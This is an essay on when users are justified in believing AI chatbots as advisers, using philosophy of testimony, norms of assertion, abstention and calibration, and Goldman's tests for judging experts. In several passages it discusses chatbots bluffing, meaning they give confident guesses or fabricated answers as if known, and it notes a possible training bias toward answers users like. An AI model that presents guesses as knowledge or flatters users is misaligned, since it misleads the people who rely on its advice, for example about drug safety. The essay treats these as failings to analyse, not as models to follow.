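# Trust in AI advisers: what makes their answers worth believing and what admitting ignorance adds

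## What it means to take an adviser's word

An adviser is any source, human or AI, that someone consults on a question they cannot easily settle alone. Philosophers call a statement testimony when it is offered as true and a hearer may believe it because the source said it. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, have long asked when a hearer is right to believe testimony. People now ask AI chatbots many questions they once took to a doctor, a lawyer or a well-read friend. Researchers who work on trust in AI advisers study how far these systems deserve belief and how far people in fact believe them. Some of them study how an occasional "I don't know" affects the credibility of a source's other statements.

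Suppose a man has taken a blood thinner for years and his doctor has just prescribed a second drug. The pharmacy is closed, so he asks a chatbot whether the two are safe together, and it answers clearly that they are. He knows no pharmacology and can't check the answer before the first tablet is due. But he remembers that when he asked the same chatbot a week earlier whether a certain herbal tea affects clotting, it said it didn't know.

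He might take the chatbot's earlier "I don't know" about the tea as a good sign, since the chatbot evidently does not answer every question and so perhaps had some basis for its answer about the tablets. He might as easily take it as a bad sign, because the tea question was also about clotting and the chatbot could not answer it. Or he might think that the tea has no bearing on the tablets. Each reading is reasonable under some assumption about why the chatbot said "I don't know", but he has no idea why it did.

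### Checking, relying and trusting

If the man could look up the interaction in a reference work he understood, he could rely on that check instead of the chatbot's word. *Truth and Truthfulness* (Williams, 2002) describes the extreme case, in which a speaker states what everyone present can see. A child learning to talk who hears an adult remark on a cat in plain view does not have to depend on the adult's care or honesty, because the adult is in no better position to know.

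When people can't check an answer, they often rely on its source, which means they act on the answer or adopt it, whatever their attitude to the source. People rely on a thermometer because its readings have matched the temperature so far, and nobody supposes that it means to inform anyone. One can rely on people in the same way. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, his neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

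On Baier's account, trust also involves relying on another person's good will. One of her examples is close to that of the man with the tablets. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions in a foreign city trusts the stranger to point the right way or admit to not knowing it, so admitting ignorance is part of what the stranger is trusted to do. A well-meaning stranger who guesses and confidently points the wrong way has hardly betrayed the traveller, though the traveller has a complaint. Baier's wording allows for this, since she says the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later philosophers ignored the possibility of being merely let down and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal.

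It can be sensible to rely on an adviser whom it would be foolish to trust. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) describes a careless tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. The client has good reason to rely on the figures but no reason to trust the adviser. Much of what could make a chatbot's answers dependable, such as testing by the company that built it, works like the boss's audit. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can also be trusted in Baier's fuller sense, and Pritchard thinks that today's generative systems cannot be.

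Epistemic trust is the willingness to believe something on a source's word. In practice, trusting a chatbot is different from trusting an ordinary thermometer, which shows only a number. A chatbot can address any subject and also comment on its own limits, so the user has to decide how much to trust those comments as well.

### Competence and honesty

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trusting someone to do something involves relying on them to be both competent and willing to do it. For a source of information, competence means having the answer, and honesty means saying what it knows and admitting what it doesn't. A source can have one without the other.

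Williams arrives at a similar pair by imagining a small society without writing, in which people stand in different places, see different things, and need to pool what they have seen. The pool is useful only if the members have two dispositions, which he calls Accuracy and Sincerity. Accuracy is taking the trouble to acquire true beliefs and to bring them to the pool in reliable form. Sincerity is saying what one actually believes. The society cannot take Sincerity for granted, because people who can reflect can also conceal. A hunter who has found prey, for example, may prefer to keep it for his own family. The society cannot take Accuracy for granted either, since laziness and wishful thinking get in the way.

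Colin McGinn, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, illustrates the two failures with a cigarette company executive. The executive may know the evidence of harm and be unwilling to state it. Or he may have avoided that evidence because he did not want it to be true, and now sincerely believe that smoking does no harm. A smoker who asks him for advice might hear the same reassurance in both cases, but the remedies differ. More study would help only the self-deceived executive, and a stronger motive for candour would help only the one who already knows the evidence.

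An adviser can also give correct answers without being sincere. Pritchard uses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well at school because her job requires it. Her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them, but Pritchard expects that a pupil who found out she didn't believe it would feel betrayed. Such a source would be good enough for the man with the tablets, as long as the textbook covers his question. But nothing obliges the teacher to get it right on questions the textbook leaves out, and there her pupils have only her candour to rely on.

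A careful and candid adviser can still be wrong. A review of Williams's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a member of the small society who shouts that a bear is coming, when what approaches is an enemy in a bear suit. He has looked as carefully as anyone could and says what he believes, but he is wrong. So a hearer who wants a competent adviser needs one who is likely to be right, not just one who makes an effort.

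The philosopher Edward Craig built this demand into the notion of a good informant. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) Craig set aside the usual search for a definition of knowledge and asked what people need the concept for. His answer was that they need it to flag the people worth asking. Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, list the features of such a person. A good informant on some question

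- is as likely to be right about it as the inquirer's current needs require;
- is honest;
- can make the inquirer believe the answer;
- is accessible to the inquirer here and now;
- is understandable to the inquirer;
- is detectable by the inquirer as a good informant on that question.

Craig did not mean his list of a good informant's features as a strict definition, and people apply the concept even when some of the features are missing. The list treats being likely to be right and being honest as separate features. How likely an informant must be to be right depends on the inquirer's needs, so someone who could be a good informant about the best coffee in town may be far from reliable enough on drug interactions.

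The man has the most trouble with detectability. In Craig's imagined community, a person who wants to know whether a tiger is approaching looks for someone at the top of a tree, because that position is easy to see and closely correlated with being right about tigers. With the pharmacy closed, the man has no comparable sign to look for. The "I don't know" he remembers might serve as one, since he can observe it, but it may or may not correlate with being right about other things.

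Craig also separated informants from mere sources of information, and tied the concept of knowledge only to informants. MacBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, explains the difference as partly ethical. An informant cooperates and understands why the inquirer wants to know. A pharmacist who understood why the man was asking would probably ask about his dose and his other medicines before answering, which even an accurate printed table of interactions would not do.

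An honest "I don't know" takes both competence and honesty. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that competence has a second layer, the ability to recognise the limits of one's own reliability. Epistemic humility is their term for a system's ability to show users those limits when they are deciding whether to rely on it. An accurate system lacks humility if it overstates its certainty about correct answers, and an inaccurate one can still have it if it flags its fabrications as unverified. They don't count occasional abstention or generic disclaimers as humility.

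A source that lacks an answer can go wrong in two ways. It may not notice that it doesn't know and give a false answer in good faith, or it may notice and answer anyway. The hearer gets a confident sentence in both cases. Karnatak and colleagues apply this to AI systems without assuming that the systems have beliefs or self-awareness. They ask whether a system's outputs function as if it had them, and on that reading one can call a chatbot honest without claiming that it has a conscience.

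### Terms for what advisers do with questions

Several of the things an adviser can do with a question look alike on a screen, and discussions of AI often run them together.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Declining to answer because one does not know | "I don't know whether that tea affects clotting." |
| Policy refusal | Declining to answer because of a judgement that the request is harmful or not permitted, whatever one knows | "I can't help with working out a fatal dose." |
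| Hedge | Wording that gives an answer but marks it as uncertain | "I'm not sure, but I think the two drugs are safe together." |
| Bluffing | Giving an answer as if known when it is a guess, with or without any intention to deceive | "The two drugs are safe together," as a guess |
| Calibration | The match between stated confidence and how often the source is right at that level of confidence | Of 100 answers marked "90% sure", about 90 are right |
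| Coverage | The share of questions that an adviser answers instead of abstaining | The adviser answers 80 questions out of 100, so coverage is 80% |
| Selective accuracy | The share of answered questions that are answered correctly | Of those 80 answers 72 are right, so selective accuracy is 90% |

A user can learn something about what an adviser knows from an abstention, but not from a policy refusal. If the chatbot gave its reply about the tea because of a rule against discussing herbal remedies, the reply was a policy refusal worded as an abstention, and the man can learn nothing from it about the chatbot's knowledge of clotting. An adviser can also be well calibrated without being knowledgeable. One that is right 60% of the time and always gives its confidence as 60% is perfectly calibrated, but few people would want to take tablets on its advice.

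Coverage and selective accuracy need to be read together. An adviser that answered only one question in a hundred, and got it right, would have a selective accuracy of 100% but be nearly useless. Suppose the adviser in the table stops abstaining and guesses at the 20 questions it used to leave unanswered, getting 6 of them right. Coverage rises to 100% and the number of correct answers rises from 72 to 78, but selective accuracy falls from 90% to 78%. A person who cannot tell the guesses from the other answers now has less reason to trust any one of them.

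It is hard to tell a chatbot's well-supported answers from its guesses by their wording, because of how chatbots produce text. The language model behind a chatbot builds its reply one word, or part of a word, at a time. Training on an enormous body of text has adjusted it to give each possible next piece a probability. The program picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Where the training text stated a fact many times, one continuation may be far more probable than the others. Where the fact was rare, several may be about equally probable, and the program still picks one. The sentence can be equally grammatical and assured in both cases.

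Karnatak and colleagues cite research in which users treated fluent, confident presentation as a sign of credibility even where it did not reflect accuracy. Users may carry this habit over from conversation between people, where a halting answer often does mean the speaker is guessing. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots pose a new problem. A chatbot produces the words "I don't know" by the same step-by-step procedure as every other reply, so their appearance does not prove that anything in the system detected a gap in its knowledge.

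The man's hopeful reading of the reply about the tea assumes that a source's answers are more believable if it sometimes says "I don't know." A colleague who admits ignorance would have said so if he didn't know the answer to this question, whereas one who answers everything would have answered regardless. But this reasoning works only if the source says "I don't know" when it actually doesn't know. If it said so at random, its other answers would be no more likely to be right.

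## Deciding what kind of source an AI adviser is

If the pharmacy were open and the pharmacist told the man that his two drugs were safe together, he would believe her, and most people would think he was right to. Philosophers disagree about what would justify his belief. A chatbot can give him the same answer in the same words, but some of the reasons that might justify believing the pharmacist don't apply to a chatbot.

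### Why a speaker's word can justify belief

The debate is about how and when people learn from what others tell them. Hardly anyone in it doubts that they do. *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought no kind of reasoning "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony.

Reductionists, who usually claim Hume as their founder, hold that testimony justifies a belief only through the hearer's other evidence, such as what they have seen and remember. Hume argued that nothing in a report itself ties it to the facts, and that people believe witnesses because they have usually found that reports fit the facts, much as they expect fire when they see smoke. The strongest version, which *The Epistemology of Testimony* calls global reductionism, holds that anyone with a justified belief from testimony can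 give sufficient grounds for it that do not come from testimony.

Probably no one could do this. The man believes that pharmacists study drug interactions, but he learned that from other people, and he has never checked a sample of pharmacists' answers against the facts. Small children learn from their parents long before they could have gathered such evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists both points among the arguments against requiring this of hearers.

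The contemporary philosopher Elizabeth Fricker defends a more modest reductionism. In her view, a hearer needs grounds for thinking that this speaker is sincere and competent on this subject, and must stay alert to signs of the opposite, but does not have to show that testimony in general is reliable. Critics reply that hearers often lack even these grounds. Someone who asks a stranger for directions, for example, knows almost nothing about the stranger and can still learn the way.

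Reductionists hold that believing a source requires evidence of its reliability that doesn't just rest on someone else's word. They can treat a chatbot and a pharmacist alike, since a good record is evidence whether or not the source has a mind. But a chatbot's user has little evidence of this kind. An evasive manner, which may reveal that a person is insincere, may mean nothing in a chatbot. Users could look up how the chatbot scored on a medical test, but then they would be taking the testers' word. Asking it questions they can already answer would give them evidence of their own, though only about similar questions.

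Anti-reductionists think that a hearer may believe what he is told unless he has a reason not to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they regard testimony as a source of justification in itself and typically defend it a priori, without appeal to a record of past successes. There are several arguments for such a default right:

- Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, thought that nature had given people two matching tendencies, one to tell the truth and one to believe what they hear.
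- C. A. J. Coady argued from the fact that people understand one another. If the reports in some community had no regular connection with the facts, an outsider could never work out what its words meant. A community with a working language must therefore produce a good number of true reports.
- Tyler Burge argued that an intelligible statement presented as true comes, on the face of it, from a rational source, and that a rational source is a guide to truth unless something interferes.

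Critics worry that a default right to believe licenses gullibility. The hearer wants to be informed, but the speaker may want to influence the hearer, so the truth of a statement is only one possible explanation of why the speaker made it. Even if Coady's argument succeeds, it concerns a community's reports as a whole, and one speaker could still be wrong most of the time about one subject.

The three arguments apply to chatbots to different degrees. Reid's rests on human nature. Coady's may partly apply, because language models learn from text whose writers mostly used words in regular connection with the facts. This supports a chatbot's answers on common topics better than its answers on rare drug combinations. Burge's treats intelligible speech as a sign of reason, but a language model can produce intelligible sentences just by predicting text. A defender might say that the model still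 draws on the reason of the people who wrote the text it learned from. Even then, the default of believing what we are told gives way to contrary evidence, and a user who has heard that chatbots invent answers has such evidence.

A third group of philosophers holds the assurance view, on which a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement, and argues that telling gives the hearer a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. A review of Moran's book *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the difference. A guest who sees the host go to the fridge for another beer has evidence that there is beer in it. If the host instead tells the guest that there is beer in the fridge, the host also freely takes responsibility for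 the truth of what the guest comes to believe. Edward Hinchman, in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes the speaker as taking on part of the responsibility for the hearer's belief. If someone later challenges the hearer, he can pass the challenge back to the speaker.

The reviewer objects that many philosophers use "evidence" and "reason" interchangeably, which would make an assurance a distinctive kind of evidence. A more practical problem is that a careless host can give an assurance as easily as a careful one. Moran allows for this by making the quality of the reason depend on background conditions, so a hearer still has to care whether the speaker is likely to be right.

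A chatbot's answer seems to come with no assurance unless the company behind it gives one, and many chatbots carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes. If there is no assurance, the man is like the guest who sees the host walk to the fridge and infers that there is beer. Such evidence can be good, since hosts usually know whether they have beer. But the man has to weigh the chatbot's answer as evidence and cannot simply take its word.

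### Whether a chatbot's answer counts as testimony

Ernest Sosa thinks people learn from testimony in much the same way as they learn from instruments. He describes thermometers and calculators as answering questions, and calls an instrument reliable if it tends to answer them correctly. On this instrument view, a chatbot is another device, to be judged only by how often it is right.

Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, object that no instrument is reliable on its own. Early thermometers that worked on different principles agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath, and scientists had to adjust the thermometers against one another over successive generations. Two chatbots might likewise agree on every textbook question but disagree about an unusual pair of drugs. Sosa could accept this and still hold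 that an instrument gives knowledge once people have made it reliable.

In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues distinguish chatbots from instruments such as thermometers because users can ask a chatbot follow-up questions and challenge its answers, and it may then reply that it made a mistake.

Freiman and Miller also discuss Sanford Goldberg's objection that instruments do not testify. When a father reads 38.2°C on a thermometer, its makers may have vouched for the thermometer in general, but nobody has vouched for that reading. The same holds for a chatbot whose developers have tested it thoroughly, because none of them has seen its sentence about the two drugs. Freiman and Miller reply that human messengers often don't vouch for what they say either. In their example, a constable who wants to know how his wife is asks a paperboy,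 and the question and its answer pass along a chain of neighbours. The paperboy who reports that she is fine is responsible only for passing the message on correctly, but the constable still learns how she is.

But the constable's wife, at the start of that chain, knew how she was. Fricker makes a similar assumption about automated airport announcements, which she calls "fake testimony". She thinks passengers can believe them because they relay what is known. A language model can produce a sentence about two drugs that no person has ever written or known to be true, and in that case the chain doesn't start with someone who knows.

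Other philosophers ask whether a source that cannot lie can assert anything. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine asserts only in an impoverished sense, because nobody has given it a way to say one thing while believing another. In his view, a mismatch between its output and its internal state is just a malfunction. Philip Nickel and Billy Wheeler disagree, arguing that a designer can build insincerity into a machine. For example, Freiman and Miller learned from an engineer that the recorded message "your call is third in line" may give a number chosen to stop the caller from hanging up.

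Freiman and Miller themselves think that the ability to be insincere is too much to require. An airport announcement informs passengers equally well whether an employee or a computer makes it. They call a machine's output quasi-testimony if people designed the machine to produce it in a way that sufficiently resembles human testimony, and if the output conforms to a norm that derives from, or resembles, the norm for human testimony in the same setting.

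Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, think that generative AI fails the second part of the definition. People vouch for what an airport recording says, but nobody can predict exactly what a language model will say, so it is hard to see how its answers conform to a norm. Freiman and Miller could reply that this depends on how the model is designed. A chatbot that guesses whenever it lacks an answer would not give quasi-testimony by their definition, but one built to withhold its guesses might.

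Freiman's later paper, *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024), drops the norm from the definition. It argues that the usual theories exclude machines by assuming that a testifier has intentions, can be held to standards, and can be an object of trust. Freiman agrees that machines lack these features. His new concept, AI-testimony, covers true statements that an AI generates and delivers with no other person directly involved, and that the user experiences much like a human's testimony.

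Freiman presents his concept as an account of how people gain knowledge from chatbots, but taken literally it would include a lucky guess. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, complains that such revised concepts do little to show when people should rely on AI. Bell would keep the human concept and reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, while noting where the likeness fails. Still, Freiman wanted a way to discuss beliefs that people get from machines without attributing human agency to the machines, and his concept does provide that.

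Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from theories on which words mean something only if a speaker intends something by them or follows a convention. Those theories imply that a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless, yet people learn from them. Mallory proposes that users play a game of make-believe in which somebody has answered them. Make-believe can teach people about the real world. For example, someone who hears that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot imagines a boot and learns where the town is. A pocket calculator intends nothing by its numerals, but they depend in a regular way on the sum the user typed in. Friends with a Ouija board can play a similar game, but the board's messages do not depend on the facts in this way.

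Álvarez and Espinosa reply that beliefs formed in such a game are poorly supported. A user who says that the chatbot is reliable because it has a good database must explain how he knows that. Mallory can grant this, because he means only to explain how people make sense of chatbots. He holds that how far to believe one depends on facts about its design and training data. He also admits that some users think they are talking to a person, and so are not playing a game. On his account, the man's chatbot played a character who admitted ignorance about the tea. Whether the man can conclude anything about real drugs depends on what in the machine produced that reply.

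The blogger TsviBT, in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), makes a different complaint, mainly about people who publish large language model (LLM) output as if they had written it. Someone who asserts something stakes part of their reputation on it. Others can track how often that person is right on each subject and can ask follow-up questions. TsviBT thinks nobody is accountable for generated text in this way. The essay adds that people asked about a specialised topic generally just say they don't know, and that LLMs do so much less often, at least in reproductive biology, where TsviBT had tried them. One could reply that readers also learn from the books of dead authors, whom they cannot question, though those authors did stake their reputations on what they wrote.

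In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) turn this complaint into an argument, using the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it with reasons. They argue that a machine cannot make this commitment, and so cannot assert anything, because nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. Brandom's example is a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" in front of red things. The squawk indicates something red, as a photocell might, but the parrot has made no claim that it could defend. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a human vouches for it.

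That seems too strong, because Brandom himself allows a listener to infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady can answer that the listener is relying on his own judgement of the parrot, and is responsible if that judgement proves wrong. They also accept that a person of sound judgement may vouch for a machine after watching it perform reliably, even without a full explanation of how it works. So they can agree with Sosa that a good record supports belief, but they would still insist that some person has to answer for relying on it.

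Some of the disagreement is about what the word "assertion" should cover. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, argues that machine output satisfies different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain people's conflicting intuitions. *Chatting with Bots* proposes an intermediate category, "proto-assertion". Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts AI testimony without the prefix "quasi". The man with the tablets can leave the choice of word open, but he needs to know whether anything keeps the chatbot from guessing, as a good pharmacist's standards keep her from guessing.

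### Why withholding an answer can be informative

Philosophers call such a standard a norm of assertion, a rule about when it is proper to assert something. The best-known proposal is Timothy Williamson's, that one should assert only what one knows. He supports it with facts about ordinary conversation. "How do you know?" is a fair response to almost any assertion, even though the speaker never mentioned knowing. "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. And if a friend with no inside information flatly tells a lottery player that their ticket has lost, the player can reasonably object that the friend doesn't know this, even though it is almost certainly true.

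Others find this norm too strict, because a careful speaker with excellent evidence breaks it whenever she turns out to be wrong, even if nobody would blame her. Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher raises another problem. The teacher doesn't believe in evolution and so doesn't know that it happened, but she seems to do nothing improper by teaching it. Lackey therefore prefers a norm that requires that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe the statement. If the norm is weaker or different, a hearer can conclude different things from what a speaker says.

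| Norm | A speaker may assert something only if | What an answer tells the hearer if the speaker complied |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | she knows it | It is true, and not by luck |
| Truth | it is true | It is true, but she may have guessed |
| Reasonable belief | it is reasonable for her to believe it | She has good grounds but may be wrong |
| Belief | she believes it | She is sincere but may have poor grounds |

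An adviser that follows the knowledge norm and takes questions on everything from clotting to medieval law will sometimes withhold an answer, because it will not know every answer and the norm forbids it to assert what it does not know. If an adviser has taken thousands of such questions and never withheld an answer, then either it knew every answer, which hardly anyone would believe, or it was not following the norm. Its answers may still be mostly right, as a good encyclopedia's are, but the fact that it answered is no sign that it met a standard for answering.

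The argument works equally well with the norm of reasonable belief, because any adviser asked such a wide range of questions will sometimes lack good grounds for an answer. It fails with the belief norm, because someone with a sincere opinion on everything can answer every question without breaking that norm, and their willingness to answer shows only that they have opinions.

The knowledge norm limits when an adviser may answer, but does not oblige it to answer whenever it can. A doctor who knows a patient's diagnosis may refuse to tell a neighbour. Saying "I don't know" goes further than keeping silent because it is an assertion about the speaker, so the norm applies to it too. A doctor who falsely told the neighbour "I don't know" would break the norm, just as a doctor who bluffs does.

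### Disclaimers that come from training

Developers can train a language model to say "I don't know". Suppose one company trains its chatbot to say this whenever a question mentions a herb, and another trains its chatbot to say it whenever its answer would probably be wrong. Both chatbots sometimes withhold an answer, and either might have given the man the reply about the tea. But the first would answer any question about prescription drugs, whether or not it had good grounds. The chatbot's willingness to answer about the tablets is therefore a reason to believe that answer only if he was talking to the second.

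Whether a chatbot says it doesn't know might also depend on the company's interests. Freiman and Miller mention that carmakers set speedometers to read higher than the true speed, for safety and liability reasons, and a company could likewise have its chatbot claim ignorance wherever a lawsuit seems likely. A warning attached to every answer helps even less, because it does not show which answers are guesses.

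Even the second chatbot might not follow a norm the way a conscientious pharmacist does. She treats her ignorance as a reason not to answer, can explain why, and would be ashamed to find that she had guessed. We don't call a pocket calculator honest for showing an error message when someone tries to divide by zero, but its user can still rely on that message.

Several philosophers think imitation of this sort falls short of asserting. Schlangen (2025) holds that a commitment must be one that can have consequences if broken. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) require that others can sanction an asserter. As Álvarez and Espinosa report their conditions, hearers must keep track of the asserter's credibility, the asserter must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn think a language model could meet the first two conditions but not the last. Magnus, Buccella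 and D'Cruz argue similarly in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots say sorry because people say such things, and that there are reasons to doubt they can apologise at all. A chatbot might also say "I don't know" because people say it.

If the chatbot withholds an answer exactly where it would have been wrong, the man learns as much from it as he would from a pharmacist who did the same out of conscience. Whether the restraint comes from conscience or training may still matter on unfamiliar questions. A pharmacist who understands why she should not guess can apply that understanding to a drug that came out last week, while a chatbot's trained habit of disclaiming may or may not extend to questions unlike those in training. But even a conscientious pharmacist can misjudge what she knows. To find out how well abstentions match ignorance in either case, someone has to compare the questions each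 adviser declines with the questions they would get wrong.

### What evidence a user needs and who answers for an error

A reductionist would want the man to have evidence about how this chatbot handles this kind of question, including what makes it decline to answer. An anti-reductionist might let him believe it by default, provided that a chatbot counts as a speaker. But once he learns that chatbots make mistakes about medicines, he needs something to outweigh that, and this will be much the same evidence the reductionist wanted. On the assurance view, he should also look for someone who has vouched for the answer. A hospital that offered patients a chatbot and promised to stand by its advice would give him that assurance, unlike a general-purpose chatbot with a warning notice. He would still need some reason to think the hospital had been careful.

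Someone who gets a wrong answer from a pharmacist can go back to her. With a chatbot, it is less clear whom to go to. Freiman calls this a problem of "many hands", because so many people and organisations contribute to an answer that no one of them is obviously to blame. Sparrow and Flenady warn of the opposite mistake, blaming someone who never vouched for the machine and had no means of checking it. A common proposal is to treat the chatbot as a proxy that speaks for its owner. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that this still leaves a gap in responsibility, and that people must either widen their notion of responsibility to include chatbots or conclude that chatbots do not really speak.

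Some courts have ruled on chatbots' statements without a theory of assertion. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) discusses a German and a Canadian decision against companies over statements their chatbots made on the companies' own websites. The firm thinks the decisions may point to a trend towards strict liability, under which a company is liable even if it took care. Neither decision came from a high-level court, and the German one is under appeal. In lawsuits over harm from an AI system, a California law enacted in 2025, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, foreseeability and each party's share of the fault.

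Liability of this kind gives companies a motive to be careful, and it may bring the man compensation if the tablets harm him. It is not an assurance in Moran's sense, because a court imposes it and the company does not freely accept it. It also does not help him decide tonight whether the chatbot's answer was a guess.

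## Looking for outward signs of reliability

The man with the tablets can't see how the chatbot arrived at its answer, so he has to judge it by outward signs. Laypeople have the same trouble with human experts. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) examines what evidence a layperson can use. In one example, a listener in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone nearby describe the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

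Goldman concentrates on a layperson who must choose between two experts who disagree. Suppose the man asks a second chatbot, and it tells him that the two drugs are dangerous together. A default right to believe what one is told is no help here, because he cannot believe both. Goldman lists five things he might look at:

- the arguments that each expert gives;
- whether other experts agree;
- how qualified judges rate each expert, which includes credentials;
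- each expert's interests and biases;
- each expert's track record.

### Arguments and the manner of giving them

The man could ask both chatbots for their reasons. The second might say that the new drug slows the enzyme that breaks down his blood thinner. Goldman calls such a statement esoteric, meaning that a layperson cannot tell from his own knowledge whether it is true. Statements that a layperson can judge this way are exoteric. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, and a layperson is also badly placed to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion.

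The man may still learn something from how the argument goes. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes, and her opponent never rebuts hers, Goldman takes this as an inconclusive sign that she knows more. Goldman gives less weight to quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. The man could stage such a debate by pasting each chatbot's answer into the other, but a language model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, so neither chatbot might ever run out of rebuttals. He would learn more if one of them pointed out a mistake he could confirm himself, such as a misread drug name.

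Magnus surveys five methods people use to assess claims they read online, including judging by style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to pick up a field's language while learning its content. Magnus argues that chatbots break this link, because training on experts' writing gives them the experts' style whether or not a particular answer is right.

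A friendly manner can mislead as well. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One of these answers claimed that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Those who got the more conversational version found the false information more credible.

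Liao and Sundar also tested ways of prompting people to check answers. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some could click a button to check the answer, some had to click it before continuing, and some saw no prompt. Trust fell only among those who clicked. When clicking was optional, nearly half did it, and they may have been more sceptical to begin with. The icon alone, which resembles the standing notice on many chatbots, did not lower trust.

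The ginger example also bears on another of Magnus's methods, judging a claim by how plausible it sounds. He thinks this works with chatbots only for ruling answers out. He once got an answer from ChatGPT that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which the thesis's name alone shows to be wrong. A plausible answer is harder to use, in his view, because a chatbot gives no dependable sign of whether the answer is a report or speculation. Liao and Sundar's result suggests that a pleasant manner can make people less likely to rule out even absurd answers.

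### Agreement and credentials

If the man asked a third chatbot and it sided with the first, he would have two answers against one, but Goldman warns against simply counting. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own word. The same goes for a rumour heard from four people who all got it from the same place.

Suppose a chatbot says "safe" about 90% of safe drug pairs and 30% of dangerous ones. It is then three times as likely to say "safe" about a safe pair as about a dangerous one. If a second chatbot has the same rates and errs independently, both will say "safe" about 81% of safe pairs and 9% of dangerous ones, so they are nine times as likely to agree on "safe" when the pair is safe. But if the second always repeats the first, the figures stay at 90% and 30%, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single answer.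 Goldman proves that even a source that sometimes disagrees with the first adds nothing if it is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when it is right.

Chatbots from different companies may come close to this, since developers train them on much of the same public text. If many websites copied a mistake about a drug, several models may have learned it. Magnus thinks that someone who consults several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better off than someone who asks once. That may be too pessimistic where the models learned from different material or look up different documents. Disagreement is useful in any case, because if the same chatbot gives the man a different answer when he asks again, at least one of its answers was wrong. A match with a table of interactions that pharmacists compiled from clinical reports would be stronger evidence than a match with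 another chatbot's answer, though Magnus remarks that someone who has such a source hardly needs the chatbot.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts. A pharmacy school certifies a student when its staff agree that she has mastered what they regard as the basic methods and facts. A chatbot's closest equivalent is a score on a professional exam. Examiners can give people a fairly short exam because certain human abilities usually go together. A student who can answer hard questions about drug metabolism can almost certainly read a label, and will probably notice when a question is beyond her. These abilities may not go together in a chatbot, so the same score supports fewer conclusions about it.

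Magnus goes further and argues that a chatbot is not the kind of thing that could be an authority. He thinks it has a model of how people talk but no separate model of what they talk about. A model trained on everything people have written about chess might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. One objection is that researchers found good evidence that a language model trained only on records of Othello games represented the state of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training mixes such records with everything else, including Shakespeare's *Othello*, and that the other material can interfere.

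This shows that a chatbot may go wrong in ways a specialist would not, but how often it does so has to be tested. People rely on thermometers, which have no concern for truth either. Magnus also took his examples from the ChatGPT of 2023, and many chatbots now link to sources that users can inspect.

### Interests and track record

If only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, it is common sense to trust the other more. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers need not have lied, since a vested interest can also distort what people sincerely believe.

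A chatbot earns no fee, but the company behind it wants to keep its customers. The man can find out how the company makes money more easily than whether this affected the answer about his tablets. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect than one person's conflict of interest, because the colleagues a layperson might ask for a second opinion have it too. If every developer trained its chatbots to give answers that users like, comparing two chatbots would not reveal the bias.

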